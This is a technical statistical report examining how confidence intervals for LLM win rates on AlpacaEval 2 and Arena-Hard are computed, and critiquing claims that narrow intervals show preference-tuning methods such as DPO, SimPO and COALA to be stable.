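Some models stray from the line. Among the tuned versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, for example, KTO and RRHF have win rates of 17.9% and 18.1%, but KTO's interval is 4.2 points wide and RRHF's is only 3.1. Widths typically miss the line by about 0.3 points, and the benchmark's usual 100 bootstrap rounds would by themselves move a width by about that much (own calculation). A defender of the stability reading could still cite pairs like KTO and RRHF as evidence of a real difference between methods, but after accounting for the win rate and this simulation noise, the table has almost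 no variation in width left for the tuning method to explain.

The AlpacaEval 2 column supports the same conclusion, though rounding to one decimal makes it a weaker test. Six of the methods gave Mistral 7B Instruct win rates between 23.6% and 24.9%, and all six have a standard error of 1.3. The standard errors in this column are mostly 10% to 20% below the formula's values because the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, returned probabilities. The only standard error above the formula's value is the 1.1 for the Mistral SFT model, which should be at most 0.85 at a win rate of 6.2%. Kim and colleagues reprinted the 1.1 unchanged.

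### What narrows an interval at a fixed win rate

Using more prompts is the most reliable way to narrow an interval. Kim and colleagues measured their win rates in dialogue and summarization on 100 random test examples, where the standard error can reach 5 points, nearly three times the maximum on AlpacaEval 2. The same model would get a much wider interval on those 100 examples than on AlpacaEval 2.

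Ties also narrow the interval, through the term $t/4$. With 805 prompts and a win rate of 50%, the standard error falls from 1.76 percentage points without ties to 1.25 when half the prompts are ties, and to zero when all of them are. Ties can occur because the tested model and the baseline are equally good, or because the judge cannot distinguish their answers.

The extreme case is again the judge that always picks the answer shown first. When an evaluation presents each pair in both orders, as Kim and colleagues do to limit position bias, this judge gives every prompt an average score of 0.5. A bootstrap that redraws single verdicts then produces very wide intervals, but one that redraws whole prompts gets a win rate of 50% every time, so its interval has zero width even though the judge ignores the content of the answers.

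Real judges behave this way on some prompts, and each verdict that flips with the order of the answers has the same effect as a tie. Suppose a model wins half its comparisons on 100 prompts. If the judge's verdicts never flip, the interval is 19.6 points wide. If they flip on a quarter of the prompts, the width falls to 17.0 (own calculation), so a less consistent judge would make every tuning method look more stable. Feng and colleagues found about that rate of flipping for Gemini 2.5 Pro on answers of similar quality.

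Sampling several answers per prompt is another way to gain precision, and it shows what a single answer hides. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts. One is the variation between prompts in the model's expected score $x$, since some prompts are harder than others. The other is the chance variation in the score on a given prompt when the model answers it again. For a win-or-lose score the second part is $x(1-x)$, averaged over the prompts. With one answer per prompt, the two parts add up to

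$$\left(\mathrm{E}[x^2] - p^2\right) + \left(p - \mathrm{E}[x^2]\right) = p(1-p)$$

The term $\mathrm{E}[x^2]$, which describes how unevenly the model performs across prompts, cancels out. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of winning on every prompt, and another always wins on half of the prompts and always loses on the rest. These are the most even and most uneven models possible with a 50% win rate, yet both have an expected standard error of 1.76 on 805 prompts. So for win-or-lose verdicts, the standard error does not show how evenly a model performs across prompts, although the stability reading assumes it does.

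With $K$ answers per prompt, the second part shrinks to $1/K$ of its size and the first doesn't change. Ten answers per prompt would reduce the even model's standard error to 0.56 and leave the uneven model's at 1.76 (own calculation), so the interval would help show how even a model is. In one of Miller's examples, an intermediate case where the chance of success is spread uniformly from 0 to 1 across prompts, two answers cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

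Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, is no substitute. In an example Miller gives, setting the temperature to zero removes all the variation within prompts but triples the variation between them, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance with a single answer stays at 1/4. Miller advises against changing the temperature for this purpose, since it also changes the model's behaviour and possibly its average score.

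### Fractional scores

The obvious reply to all this is that AlpacaEval 2 was designed to use the judge's probabilities, so its scores are fractions and escape the formula. The reply is correct as far as the algebra goes. For any scores between 0 and 1, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = p(1-p) - \mathrm{E}[s(1-s)]$$

The last term is zero for a win or a loss and ¼ for a tie, which gives the earlier formula. For a probability of 0.8, it is 0.16. Two models with the same win rate can therefore have different standard errors if the judge's probabilities were closer to ½ for one of them. Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models uses the win-or-lose formula even for fractional scores.

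This extra term explains the comparison on which Li and Xu based their claim. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, UIDPO had a win rate of 44.8% with a standard error of 1.50, while SimPO had a win rate of 47.4% with a standard error of 1.54. The win-or-lose formula gives standard errors of 1.75 and 1.76, so the difference in win rate accounts for less than 0.01 of the 0.04 gap between the reported standard errors. The rest comes from the judge's probabilities, which reduced the variance as much as ties on 27% of the prompts would have for UIDPO and on 23% for SimPO (own calculation).

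So GPT-4 Turbo's scores were slightly less decisive for UIDPO's answers. Those answers could have been closer in quality to the baseline's, or they could have differed in ways that are hard for this judge to compare. Neither would show that UIDPO's quality was even across prompts. Li and Xu do not explain why both standard errors rose to 1.75 when Llama 3.3 70B replaced GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but the close match with the win-or-lose formula suggests that nearly all of Llama's scores were plain wins and losses. The gap between the standard errors, which Li and Xu read as a property of the tuning method, exists only when the judge's scores include its uncertainty.

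The reply is stronger for judges that rate a single answer on a scale, as in MT-Bench, because two models with the same average rating can then differ in how much their ratings vary. But the average still limits the spread. For an average rating $m$ on a scale from 0 to 10, the variance cannot exceed $m(10-m)$, so the standard deviation can be at most 4.3 when the average is 7.5 and 2.2 when it is 9.5. A better model can thus have a smaller standard error simply because its average is closer to the top of the scale.

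### The precision fallacy

Claiming that a narrow interval shows a precise measurement is more modest than claiming that it shows a stable method, but it still needs care. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) use the term "precision fallacy" for the assumption that an interval's width always indicates how precisely one knows the true value. The 95% refers to the procedure, so it does not guarantee that the narrower of two particular intervals comes from the better estimate.

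They illustrate this with a senior researcher and a PhD student who randomly divide the data from 50 participants into two halves. The student's half gives 52 ± 2 and the senior researcher's gives 53 ± 4. The student wants to give her estimate more weight because her interval is half as wide. But each half contains 25 participants from the same experiment, so weighting them equally gives the average over all 50, which is 52.5. Her interval is narrower because her 25 participants happened to vary less.

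A confidence interval can even be widest when the data are most informative. In another example from Morey and colleagues, rescuers try to locate the hatch in the middle of a 10-metre submersible, using two bubbles that rose from random points along its length. The stretch between the bubbles contains the hatch half the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence interval. When the bubbles surface almost 10 metres apart, this interval is at its widest, yet the hatch must be very close to its midpoint. When they surface at the same spot, the interval has no width, although the hatch could be up to 5 metres away in either direction.

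The problem is mild for win rates near 50%. If AlpacaEval 2 were split in two and a model won 45% of one half and 55% of the other, both halves would have a standard error of 2.48 percentage points. The problem becomes serious near zero. The Mistral SFT model in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* has 10 wins in 805 prompts. If a random split put 3 of those wins in one half and 7 in the other, the standard errors would be 0.43 and 0.65 points, and the half with fewer wins would look more precise. Weighting the halves by their apparent precision would then give a win rate of 1.05% instead of the actual 1.24% (own calculation). The interval of a model that loses almost every comparison is narrow partly because of this effect, since an unluckily low win rate also produces a small standard error.

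Misreadings of this kind are common among people with statistical training. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 surveys with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, statisticians and teachers of research methods. The surveys used very different questions, so the review gives no overall error rate, but it found misunderstandings in every group. A frequent mistake was treating a confidence interval as a prediction of future results. Expecting the win rate from a second training run to fall inside the first run's interval is a version of this mistake.

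## The view that stability has to be measured over repeated training runs

One can call a tuning method stable if repeating the training changes the results very little. Each training run applies the method only once, so checking this takes several runs, and a bootstrap over prompts can't replace them. Suppose one method always produces models with a true win rate of 40%, while another produces models with true win rates anywhere between 30% and 50% and happens to produce a 40% model the one time someone uses it. The two models could have the same 805 scores, and both methods would then get the same interval.

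### Where the variation in a win rate comes from

A reported win rate depends on the training run that produced the model, the prompts in the test set, the answers the model happened to sample, and the judge's verdicts. Suppose a researcher trains $R$ models with one method, tests them all on the same $n$ prompts, samples $K$ answers to each prompt, and has the judge rule on each answer $J$ times. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average win rate is

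$$\frac{V_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{mix}}}{Rn} + \frac{V_{\text{answer}}}{RnK} + \frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{RnKJ}$$

$V_{\text{run}}$ is the variance of the trained models' true win rates. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ arises because some prompts are harder for every model the method produces, and $V_{\text{mix}}$ arises because two runs with the same overall win rate can win on different prompts. The last two terms are the variance from chance in the answers and in the verdicts. The formula omits a judge's constant biases because they don't change from one repetition to the next.

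For most published win rates, $R = K = J = 1$, so $n$ divides every term except $V_{\text{run}}$. The bootstrap over prompts estimates the sum of the other four terms. A larger test set can therefore make the interval arbitrarily narrow without reducing the variation between runs.

For example, take a model with a prompt standard error of 1.75 points, about the most that 805 prompts allow, and suppose that the true win rate has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The combined standard error is

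$$\sqrt{1.75^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.7$$

The interval for the method's average win rate should therefore be ±5.2 points. The usual interval of ±3.4 points would contain that average only about 80% of the time (own calculation). If half of the prompt variance comes from $V_{\text{prompt}}$, doubling the number of prompts would lower the combined standard error from 2.7 to 2.4 points, and training a second model would lower it to 2.1.

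### Experiments that repeat the training

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) mainly study how to choose pairs of answers for labelling in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, but they also checked how much their results depend on chance. They started from a 2024 Llama model with 8 billion parameters, already trained to imitate example answers, and tuned it on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. They trained five models with each of three methods (DPO, SimPO and IPO, a DPO variant with a squared loss), changing only the random seed. They also ran DPO five times with the same seed. The win rates in the table below are the starting model's 8.3% plus the reported average gains, and the other columns give standard deviations between runs in percentage points.

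| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (mathematics) | TruthfulQA (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, five seeds | 11.1% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| DPO, one seed five times | 11.3% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| SimPO, five seeds | 35.6% | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| IPO, five seeds | 38.7% | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

At SimPO's win rate, the standard error over 805 prompts is at most 1.7 points, less than half of the 3.6-point spread between runs. Some of that spread comes from chance in the answers and verdicts, but even if chance contributed the full 1.7 points, training would still account for 3.2 (own calculation). A bootstrap interval from a single SimPO run would leave out most of this variation.

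Melikidze and colleagues describe the set-up as "highly stable" for SimPO and IPO too, citing the small deviations on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. They treat a difference of 0.8 points on these benchmarks as significant. That seems reasonable for DPO, whose average over all four benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. For SimPO, the standard deviation was 1.5 points, so two runs that differ only in seed would be 1.7 points apart on average (own calculation).

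DPO looks by far the steadiest of the three on AlpacaEval 2, but it also raised the win rate by only 2.8 points, compared with 27.3 for SimPO. Relative to these gains, DPO's results varied more than SimPO's (21% against 13%). The comparison also depends on the scale. In percentage points, SimPO's standard deviation is six times DPO's, and with five runs each, a ratio above 3.1 is significant at the 5% level. On the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry model, the ratio is only about 2.6 (own calculation), which is below that threshold. These runs therefore don't show whether DPO is more repeatable than SimPO or just had less effect with these settings.

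DPO runs that shared a seed varied about as much as runs with different seeds. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the same-seed variation to hardware and software, for instance rounding errors that depend on the order in which several processors add numbers. They also suspect that generating new answers for AlpacaEval 2 adds noise.

### Repetitions that leave the training alone

Some papers report results "over five seeds" from only one trained model. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) propose RePO, which treats a preference as a judgment of how far each answer falls short of the best available one. They tuned two Qwen3 models from 2025 with RePO and several rival methods, then had each tuned model answer mathematics problems five times at temperature 0.7, with a new sampling seed each time. On GSM8K, the smaller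 model tuned with DPO scored 76.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points and a 95% interval from 75.0% to 77.2%.

They conclude that their comparisons are robust to sampling variation, and the design supports that. But it holds the weights fixed, so it does not measure $V_{\text{run}}$. Their AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard results have no such intervals and come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

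The experiment is more useful for separating $V_{\text{answer}}$ from the rest. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the right-or-wrong formula gives a standard error of 1.2 points for an accuracy of 76.1%. Across the seven tuning methods on the smaller model, the variance between sampling seeds was a little under half of the total variance from that formula (own calculation). The rest comes from the choice of problems. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the standard deviation between sampling seeds ranged from 3.1 to 8.4 points for the same seven methods.

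*ReasonBENCH*, which reruns fixed reasoning systems 30 times, found that setting the temperature to zero does not remove this kind of variation. Scores varied about as much as at 0.7, and in some cases more. In its comparison of reasoning strategies, effects shared by a whole run made up only 1.2% of the variance in scores on single test items, but such a small share can still matter for an average over many items. In the worked example above, variation between training runs is less than 0.2% of the variance of a single verdict but 57% of the variance of the win rate, because averaging over prompts shrinks all the other sources of variance.

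The width of an interval over runs depends on both the number of runs and their spread. With ten times as many runs, the intervals in *ReasonBENCH* shrank by close to the factor of $\sqrt{10}$ that theory predicts. Dividing an interval's half-width by 1.96 and multiplying by $\sqrt R$, where $R$ is the number of runs, gives the standard deviation of single runs. An interval of ±1 point therefore implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 points if it comes from 3 runs and 2.8 if it comes from 30 (own calculation).

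### Changing the starting model or the settings

A developer who adopts a published method will probably apply it to a different model with different settings, and may care more about how results vary with those changes than with the seed. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* tests RDPO, a method that uses both preferences and ratings of how much better the preferred answer is. Across three older starting models (Zephyr 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B), RDPO's win rate varied less than those of the rival methods, so the paper calls it the most consistently well-performing method "across the choices" of starting model.

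That is a fair description of three results, but it is weaker evidence about other models, partly because three values are too few to show much about spread, and partly because each win rate is measured against the starting model, so the baseline changes along with the model. The paper also tests what happens when some of the ratings are wrong. Swapping the ratings in up to 30% of the pairs quickly made RDPO worse when it was set to trust them strongly, but made almost no difference with a more cautious setting.

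*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) focuses mainly on sensitivity to settings. It compares a new method, MMPO, with DPO and SimPO at three values of the coefficient $\beta$ (0.01, 0.05 and 0.5). Training lasted five epochs (passes through the data), and length-controlled win rates were measured against the model before preference tuning. On Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, DPO's win rate fell from 44.7% to 11.8% during training with $\beta = 0.01$, but finished at 51.4% with $\beta = 0.05$. MMPO finished between 51% and 54% at all three values.

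The drop in DPO's win rate is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of test prompts, but the comparison is less favourable to MMPO than it looks. MMPO multiplies the reference model's log-probabilities by $\beta$ and then rescales the results within each training batch to run from roughly 0 to 1, which cancels most of the effect of $\beta$. Its insensitivity to $\beta$ is therefore largely built in, and Najafi and Fyshe themselves suggest that the rescaling is the main reason for it. MMPO was, however, sensitive to the length of training. Its win rate on the same model was 62% to 67% after two epochs, and more than ten points lower after longer training.

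A method that needs careful tuning can also reach a higher peak win rate. On a model with 360 million parameters, DPO's best win rate was 71.8% and MMPO's was 67.5%. Someone able to search for good settings might reasonably prefer DPO there, even though its win rate later fell to 53.2%.

### COALA's three runs

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* bases a claim about robustness on repeated runs. Its method, COALA, freezes the language model and trains a small network on top of it. The paper compares four methods on nine combinations of model and training data, and reports means and standard deviations over three runs. It cites COALA's "substantially lower variance" in most of the combinations and concludes that convex optimization makes alignment more robust. Its example is Llama 3.1 8B tuned on tutoring conversations, where COALA has a length-controlled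 win rate of 40.90 ± 0.09 and ORPO has 23.87 ± 0.60. DPO's result in the same table is nearly the same as COALA's, at 40.68 ± 0.10.

Three runs give a very imprecise estimate of spread. If the results of single runs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $s$ is the standard deviation observed over $R$ runs, then $(R-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom. For three runs, this quantity lies between 0.051 and 7.38 in 95% of cases, which gives an interval for $\sigma$ from about 0.5 to 6.3 times $s$. COALA's true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.57 points, DPO's from 0.05 to 0.63, and ORPO's from 0.31 to 3.8. These intervals, like the other tests in this part, are this report's own calculations.

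To compare two methods, one can take the ratio $f$ of their observed variances. If both have the same true variance and three runs each, the chance of a ratio above $f$ is $1/(1+f)$. A two-sided test at the 5% level allows 2.5% on each side, which requires $f = 39$, so one standard deviation must be about 6.2 times the other. ORPO's standard deviation is 6.7 times COALA's, just above this threshold (p = 0.04). DPO's is 1.1 times COALA's (p = 0.9).

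Using all nine combinations is more informative than picking one. ORPO's standard deviation is larger than COALA's in every combination, by a factor of about 4 on average (geometric mean). If the combinations were independent and the two methods equally repeatable, the probability of a result this lopsided would be less than 1 in 10,000. DPO's standard deviation is larger than COALA's in eight of the nine, by a factor of 1.9 on average, and the corresponding probability is about 4%. The exception is Mistral 7B with film reviews, where DPO varied less. The table supports the claim against ORPO well but the claim against DPO only weakly.

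The spread in the paper's example is suspiciously small. COALA's raw win rate has a standard deviation of 0.11 points across three runs, slightly less than the 0.12 points that one changed verdict among 805 would produce. The runs varied about as much as they would if three prompts were decided by coin toss and the other 802 gave the same result every time. Luck could explain part of this, since the true standard deviation may be several times larger. But COALA's design also makes nearly identical runs plausible. The final stage of training keeps the language model frozen and fits a logistic regression, which has no poor local optima. This design is arguably a better reason to expect repeatable training than the three runs are, although it guarantees only a low training loss, not a particular win rate.

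The table also shows that ORPO varied more than DPO in all nine combinations, which is harder to reconcile with earlier work. In the five-seed mathematics experiment of *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, DPO's standard deviation was nearly four times ORPO's. Both findings may be correct. If so, which method is more stable depends on the conditions, and a claim about stability should name the model, the data and the settings.

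### The cost of repeating the training

The main objection is that repeated training takes a lot of compute. Twenty runs take twenty times as much as one, and each additional model's answers must also be generated and judged, whereas a bootstrap takes almost no compute. Melikidze and colleagues put the total for their project at about 200,000 GPU-hours, including failed and preliminary experiments. Nobody is going to train the largest models twenty times to estimate a standard deviation, and results from small models may not carry over to them.

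The objection is weaker than it sounds for models of the size in these papers. The COALA paper reports over 216 training runs, enough to run each of four methods 27 times on each of two combinations of model and data. That would have meant covering fewer models and datasets, but the calculation over nine combinations shows that it isn't necessary. Three runs of each method in each of nine combinations provide as many degrees of freedom as 19 runs in one combination, as long as the ratio between the methods' spreads is similar throughout. If a paper already covers many models and datasets, a second and third run in each combination could reveal a fair amount about repeatability.

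For many readers, $V_{\text{run}}$ doesn't matter. Someone who downloads a released model gets one set of weights and will never repeat the training. They want to know how that model would do on new prompts, and they can estimate this from the ordinary interval over prompts, provided their prompts resemble the benchmark's and they would mostly agree with the judge.

A developer with the budget to train five models and release one might even do better with an erratic method than with a steady one that has the same average win rate. The best of five runs lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which is a gain of 4.2 points if the standard deviation is 3.6 points (own calculation). The real gain would be smaller, because the run with the highest measured win rate isn't always the best one.

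### A design for comparing two methods

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference one wants to detect. The figures in the table below were calculated for this report, assuming normally distributed results and a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Runs per method | 95% interval for a standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Ratio of standard deviations needed to pass | Chance of detecting a true twofold difference |
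|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 6.2 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 3.1 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 1.6 | 84% |

Twenty runs per method would be a sensible target, all starting from the same model and the same preference pairs. Each run should have a new seed that also changes the order of the training data. Failed runs should stay in the results, since the comparison is partly about failures.

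Both methods need the same tuning effort before these runs, because a badly chosen learning rate can make any method erratic. Published comparisons often don't meet this requirement. Melikidze and colleagues used search grids with 12 combinations of settings for DPO, 32 for IPO and 96 for SimPO. For the mathematics experiments with RePO, Kim and colleagues searched only over settings for their own two variants, which ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. A fairer procedure would try the same number of combinations for each method, choose between them on prompts outside the test set, and then keep the chosen settings fixed.

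All forty models should answer the same test prompts and be scored by the same judge. This removes $V_{\text{prompt}}$ from the comparison between runs, but random variation in the sampled answers remains and makes the two methods look closer in stability than they are. Suppose the true standard deviations between runs are 1 and 2 points, and sampling one answer per prompt adds a standard error of 1.24 points, which is half the variance in the earlier example. The observed standard deviations would then be about 1.6 and 2.4, a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2, and detecting that ratio with 80% probability takes more than 50 runs per method. With four answers per prompt, the ratio is about 1.8. Repeated answers also let one estimate the variance of this noise and subtract it from the observed variance between runs. With 805 prompts, four answers per prompt from each model require 128,800 verdicts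 in total.

The test compares the two variances between runs, using the thresholds in the table. It is sensitive to outliers, so one collapsed run can decide the result. The Brown-Forsythe test, which compares how far each method's runs lie from that method's median, is safer. If the average win rates differ a lot, as they did for DPO and SimPO, the analysis should be repeated on the log-odds scale. DPO and ORPO changed order between studies, so it would also be worth running the experiment on a second model before calling either method more stable.

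## Whether published intervals have the right width

A bootstrap interval over prompts leaves out the variation between training runs, but it should at least capture the variation between prompts. Otherwise, comparing widths across papers is pointless. AlpacaEval 2's standard error mostly captures the variation between prompts, because each prompt yields one score and the calculation treats prompts as the independent units. Arena-Hard's published intervals understate this variation and are roughly half as wide as they should be.

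### What Arena-Hard redraws

Li and colleagues describe their procedure as "bootstrapping the comparisons" with the baseline. The software for version 0.1 starts with 1,000 verdicts for each model, two per prompt, and puts them in a table. A verdict that one answer is "much better" gets three identical rows, while narrower wins and ties get one row each. The software pools the rows of all models, resamples as many rows as the table holds, refits the Bradley-Terry model, and repeats this 100 times.

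Tripling the rows is a simple way to make heavy defeats count for more, but the bootstrap then treats the three copies as separate observations. If the judge found every answer either much better or much worse than the baseline's, tripling would leave the win rate unchanged, but the table would have 3,000 rows instead of 1,000 and the interval would be 42% narrower.

The two verdicts on a prompt are also correlated because they compare the same two answers. A judge that prefers the baseline's answer in one order will usually prefer it in the other. Resampling the 1,000 verdicts separately counts this partly repeated information as new.

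Both problems are visible in the formulas. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of verdict $j$ on prompt $i$, $w_{ij}$ its weight (1 or 3), $M$ the total number of rows and $\hat p$ the weighted win rate. Redrawing rows gives a squared standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,(s_{ij}-\hat p)^2$$

while redrawing whole prompts, with all their rows kept together, gives about

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_i \Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,(s_{ij}-\hat p)\Big)^2$$

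When a prompt's two verdicts agree, the prompt contributes twice as much to the second formula as to the first if both verdicts are narrow, and six times as much if both are decisive. It can contribute less to the second formula only when the verdicts contradict each other, because the deviations then partly cancel.

Published tables show the effect. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, proposed a variant of SimPO with a differently shaped reward and compared the two on several 2024 models. Their SimPO version of Llama 3 8B Instruct has an Arena-Hard win rate of 32.8%, with an interval from 30.5% to 34.9%. That is a half-width of 2.2 points, whereas 500 independent prompts would give about 4.1. Solving the standard formula for the number of observations gives

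$$0.328 \times 0.672 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.022}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}750$$

This is more than the number of prompts or verdicts, but the table of rows would be this long if about 375 of the 1,000 verdicts were decisive. The other published intervals in the same table imply between roughly 1,470 and 1,970 rows, once a misprint in one of them is corrected. The line fitted earlier to the 40 models in *SimPO*, with a width of 8.9 points times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, corresponds to about 1,940 rows.

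The next table shows how the half-width for this model depends on what counts as an independent observation. All rows except the first are this report's calculations. They ignore ties and assume that decisive verdicts are equally common among wins and losses.

| Independent observations | Half-width, in points |
|---|---|
| About 1,750 rows (as published) | 2.2 |
| 1,000 verdicts, equal weights | 2.9 |
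| 1,000 verdicts, decisive ones weighted three times | 3.3 |
| 500 prompts, equal weights, verdicts always agree | 4.1 |
| 500 prompts, decisive verdicts weighted, a quarter of prompts flip with the order | 4.0 |
| 500 prompts, decisive verdicts weighted, verdicts always agree | 4.7 |

If the Arena-Hard judge was about as consistent as Gemini 2.5 Pro was in Feng and colleagues' order test, the correct half-width would be 4.0 to 4.5 points, and the published interval would cover the true win rate only 66% to 72% of the time (own calculation).

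Counting rows can also make a tuning method look more stable just because its model gets more decisive verdicts, favourable or not. If two models had the same win rate, but one got decisive verdicts on a quarter of its comparisons and the other on half, the second model's published interval would be 13% narrower, although its uncertainty over prompts would be only about 3% smaller (own calculation).

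The narrow intervals also make the benchmark look better. Li and colleagues measure separability, the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap. Among 20 models, it was 87.4% on Arena-Hard and 83.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with length control. The difference is about eight of 190 pairs, and the repeated rows could account for all of it.

The remedy is to redraw prompts, which doesn't require running a judge again. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* provides a complete matrix of scores for 72 models on the 500 prompts. The scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125 because each averages two five-level verdicts. A bootstrap over the matrix's columns would resample prompts, which are the right unit, although the average of these scores differs slightly from the official win rate because it weights narrow and heavy defeats differently.

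Readers can check newer results without access to the code. The 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0 give 1,000 verdicts if the judge sees each pair in both orders. With 1,000 verdicts, a win rate near 50% and few ties, an interval narrower than ±3.1 points would mean that the calculation still counts some verdicts more than once.

The choice of unit matters just as much for evaluations that repeat the same questions. In *Benchmaxxing Series*, a satirical blog post about bad statistics, cstorm125 (2026) simulated a model that answers 4,000 questions eight times each with an accuracy of about 56%. Redrawing the questions gave an interval of ±1.58 points. Holding the questions fixed and redrawing one of the eight answers to each gave a narrower interval, ±0.81, because this measures only the randomness of the answers. A third calculation divided the second standard error by the square root of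 the number of redraws, which gave ±0.12. This is wrong because the standard deviation of the redrawn results is already the standard error, and dividing it would let anyone make the interval as narrow as they like by redrawing more often. In 500 simulations comparing two identical models, the third interval falsely indicated a difference about 40% of the time.

### How many redraws are enough

A bootstrap interval also contains noise of its own, because it rests on a finite number of redraws. When the redrawn win rates are roughly normal, the standard deviation of the percentile at level $q$ is

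$$\frac{1}{\varphi(z_q)}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{B}}$$

standard errors, where $B$ is the number of redraws and $\varphi(z_q)$ is the height of the normal curve at that percentile. For the 2.5th percentile and 100 redraws, this is 0.27. The two ends of the interval are almost independent of each other, so the width has a standard deviation of about 0.37 standard errors.

| Redraws | Noise in the width, in standard errors | As a share of the width |
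|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 1.0% |

On Arena-Hard, Li and Xu's interval is 3.6 points wide for UIDPO and 3.8 for SimPO. With 100 redraws, the simulation noise is about 0.35 points in each width and 0.5 points in the difference between them. Two models with identical true widths would therefore show a gap of 0.2 points or more about two times out of three (own calculation), so the observed gap is not evidence about either method.

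The software fixes the random seed, so rerunning it on the same table of verdicts would give the same interval and would not reveal the noise in it. Adding another model to the table changes the random draws for every model, so a model's interval can move even if its own verdicts stay the same.

Using only 100 redraws also makes the interval about 4% too narrow on average. The usual rule for finding the 2.5th percentile of 100 values gives a point between the third and fourth lowest, which on average lies 1.88 standard errors from the centre instead of 1.96. Correcting for this would lower the estimate for the AlphaPO table from 1,750 rows to about 1,600, still far above the number of verdicts.

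The simulation by cstorm125 used only 30 redraws. The exact formula gives an interval of about ±1.34 points for the questions under the same settings (own calculation), so most of the difference from the reported ±1.58 is due to chance in the redraws.

For a win rate, 10,000 bootstrap redraws take seconds, and a formula avoids resampling noise. LMArena, which runs the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, now uses closed-form intervals in its ranking software. These formulas still depend on choosing the right independent units. A formula applied to Arena-Hard's tripled rows would produce the same narrow intervals.

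### Small test sets

Even with the correct unit and many redraws, the percentile bootstrap tends to produce intervals that are too narrow when there are few prompts. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The study compared bootstrap variants with other intervals on pass-or-fail results, continuous scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. Some of the data came from artificial distributions, including some with many zeros. The rest came from real benchmark results, from which Arawjo repeatedly drew small subsets and checked how often each type of interval contained the true value. Each comparison of intervals for a single average used 2,000 repetitions.

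Bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than their stated level in almost every case. For the difference between two models on the same pass-or-fail items, no bootstrap variant reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. Only the smooth bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to the redrawn values, kept its coverage on continuous scores and ratings, but its intervals became wider than necessary as the number of items grew. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. For the difference between two pass rates, the best choice was an interval by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before applying the usual formula.

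One of the two main reasons for the failure is that the bootstrap can't redraw an outcome that never occurred in the sample. If a model loses on every prompt of a small test set, it also loses on every prompt of every redraw, and the interval shrinks to a point at zero, as the Wald interval does.

The bootstrap also does not account for the uncertainty in its estimate of the spread. For well-behaved continuous scores, the textbook interval uses a multiplier from the t distribution and divides by $n-1$ when estimating the variance, while the bootstrap in effect uses 1.96 and divides by $n$. With 15 prompts, this makes the interval 12% too narrow and reduces its coverage from 95% to about 92%. The interval is under 2% too narrow with 100 prompts and about 0.2% too narrow with 805 (own calculation).

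Small-sample error is negligible for most headline results on AlpacaEval 2. It matters for results on subsets, such as one category of prompts, and for small test sets, such as the 100 dialogues that Kim, Bae and colleagues used for BPO. It also matters for very weak models, because near 0% the error depends on the number of wins. The untuned Mistral model, with 10 wins in 805 prompts, has a percentile bootstrap interval from 0.50% to 2.11% and a Wilson interval from 0.68% to 2.27% (own calculation). The widths are almost the same, so comparing them would not reveal that the bootstrap interval is too low at both ends.

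### Errors that no redraw can reveal

All these intervals describe how a win rate would vary under the same judge. If the judge has a systematic preference unrelated to quality, that preference affects every redraw in the same way, so it can't be detected from the interval's width.

Li and colleagues showed that style instructions can change a model's Arena-Hard score. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a 2024 model, scored 44.5% without such instructions, 53.5% when told to answer in more detail, and 37.5% when told to avoid formatting. The nine-point gain is about twice the half-width that 500 independent prompts would give, and almost four times the half-width that the benchmark's own bootstrap typically gives. With the benchmark's style control, the detailed version scored 39.8%, slightly below the ordinary version's 41.7%.

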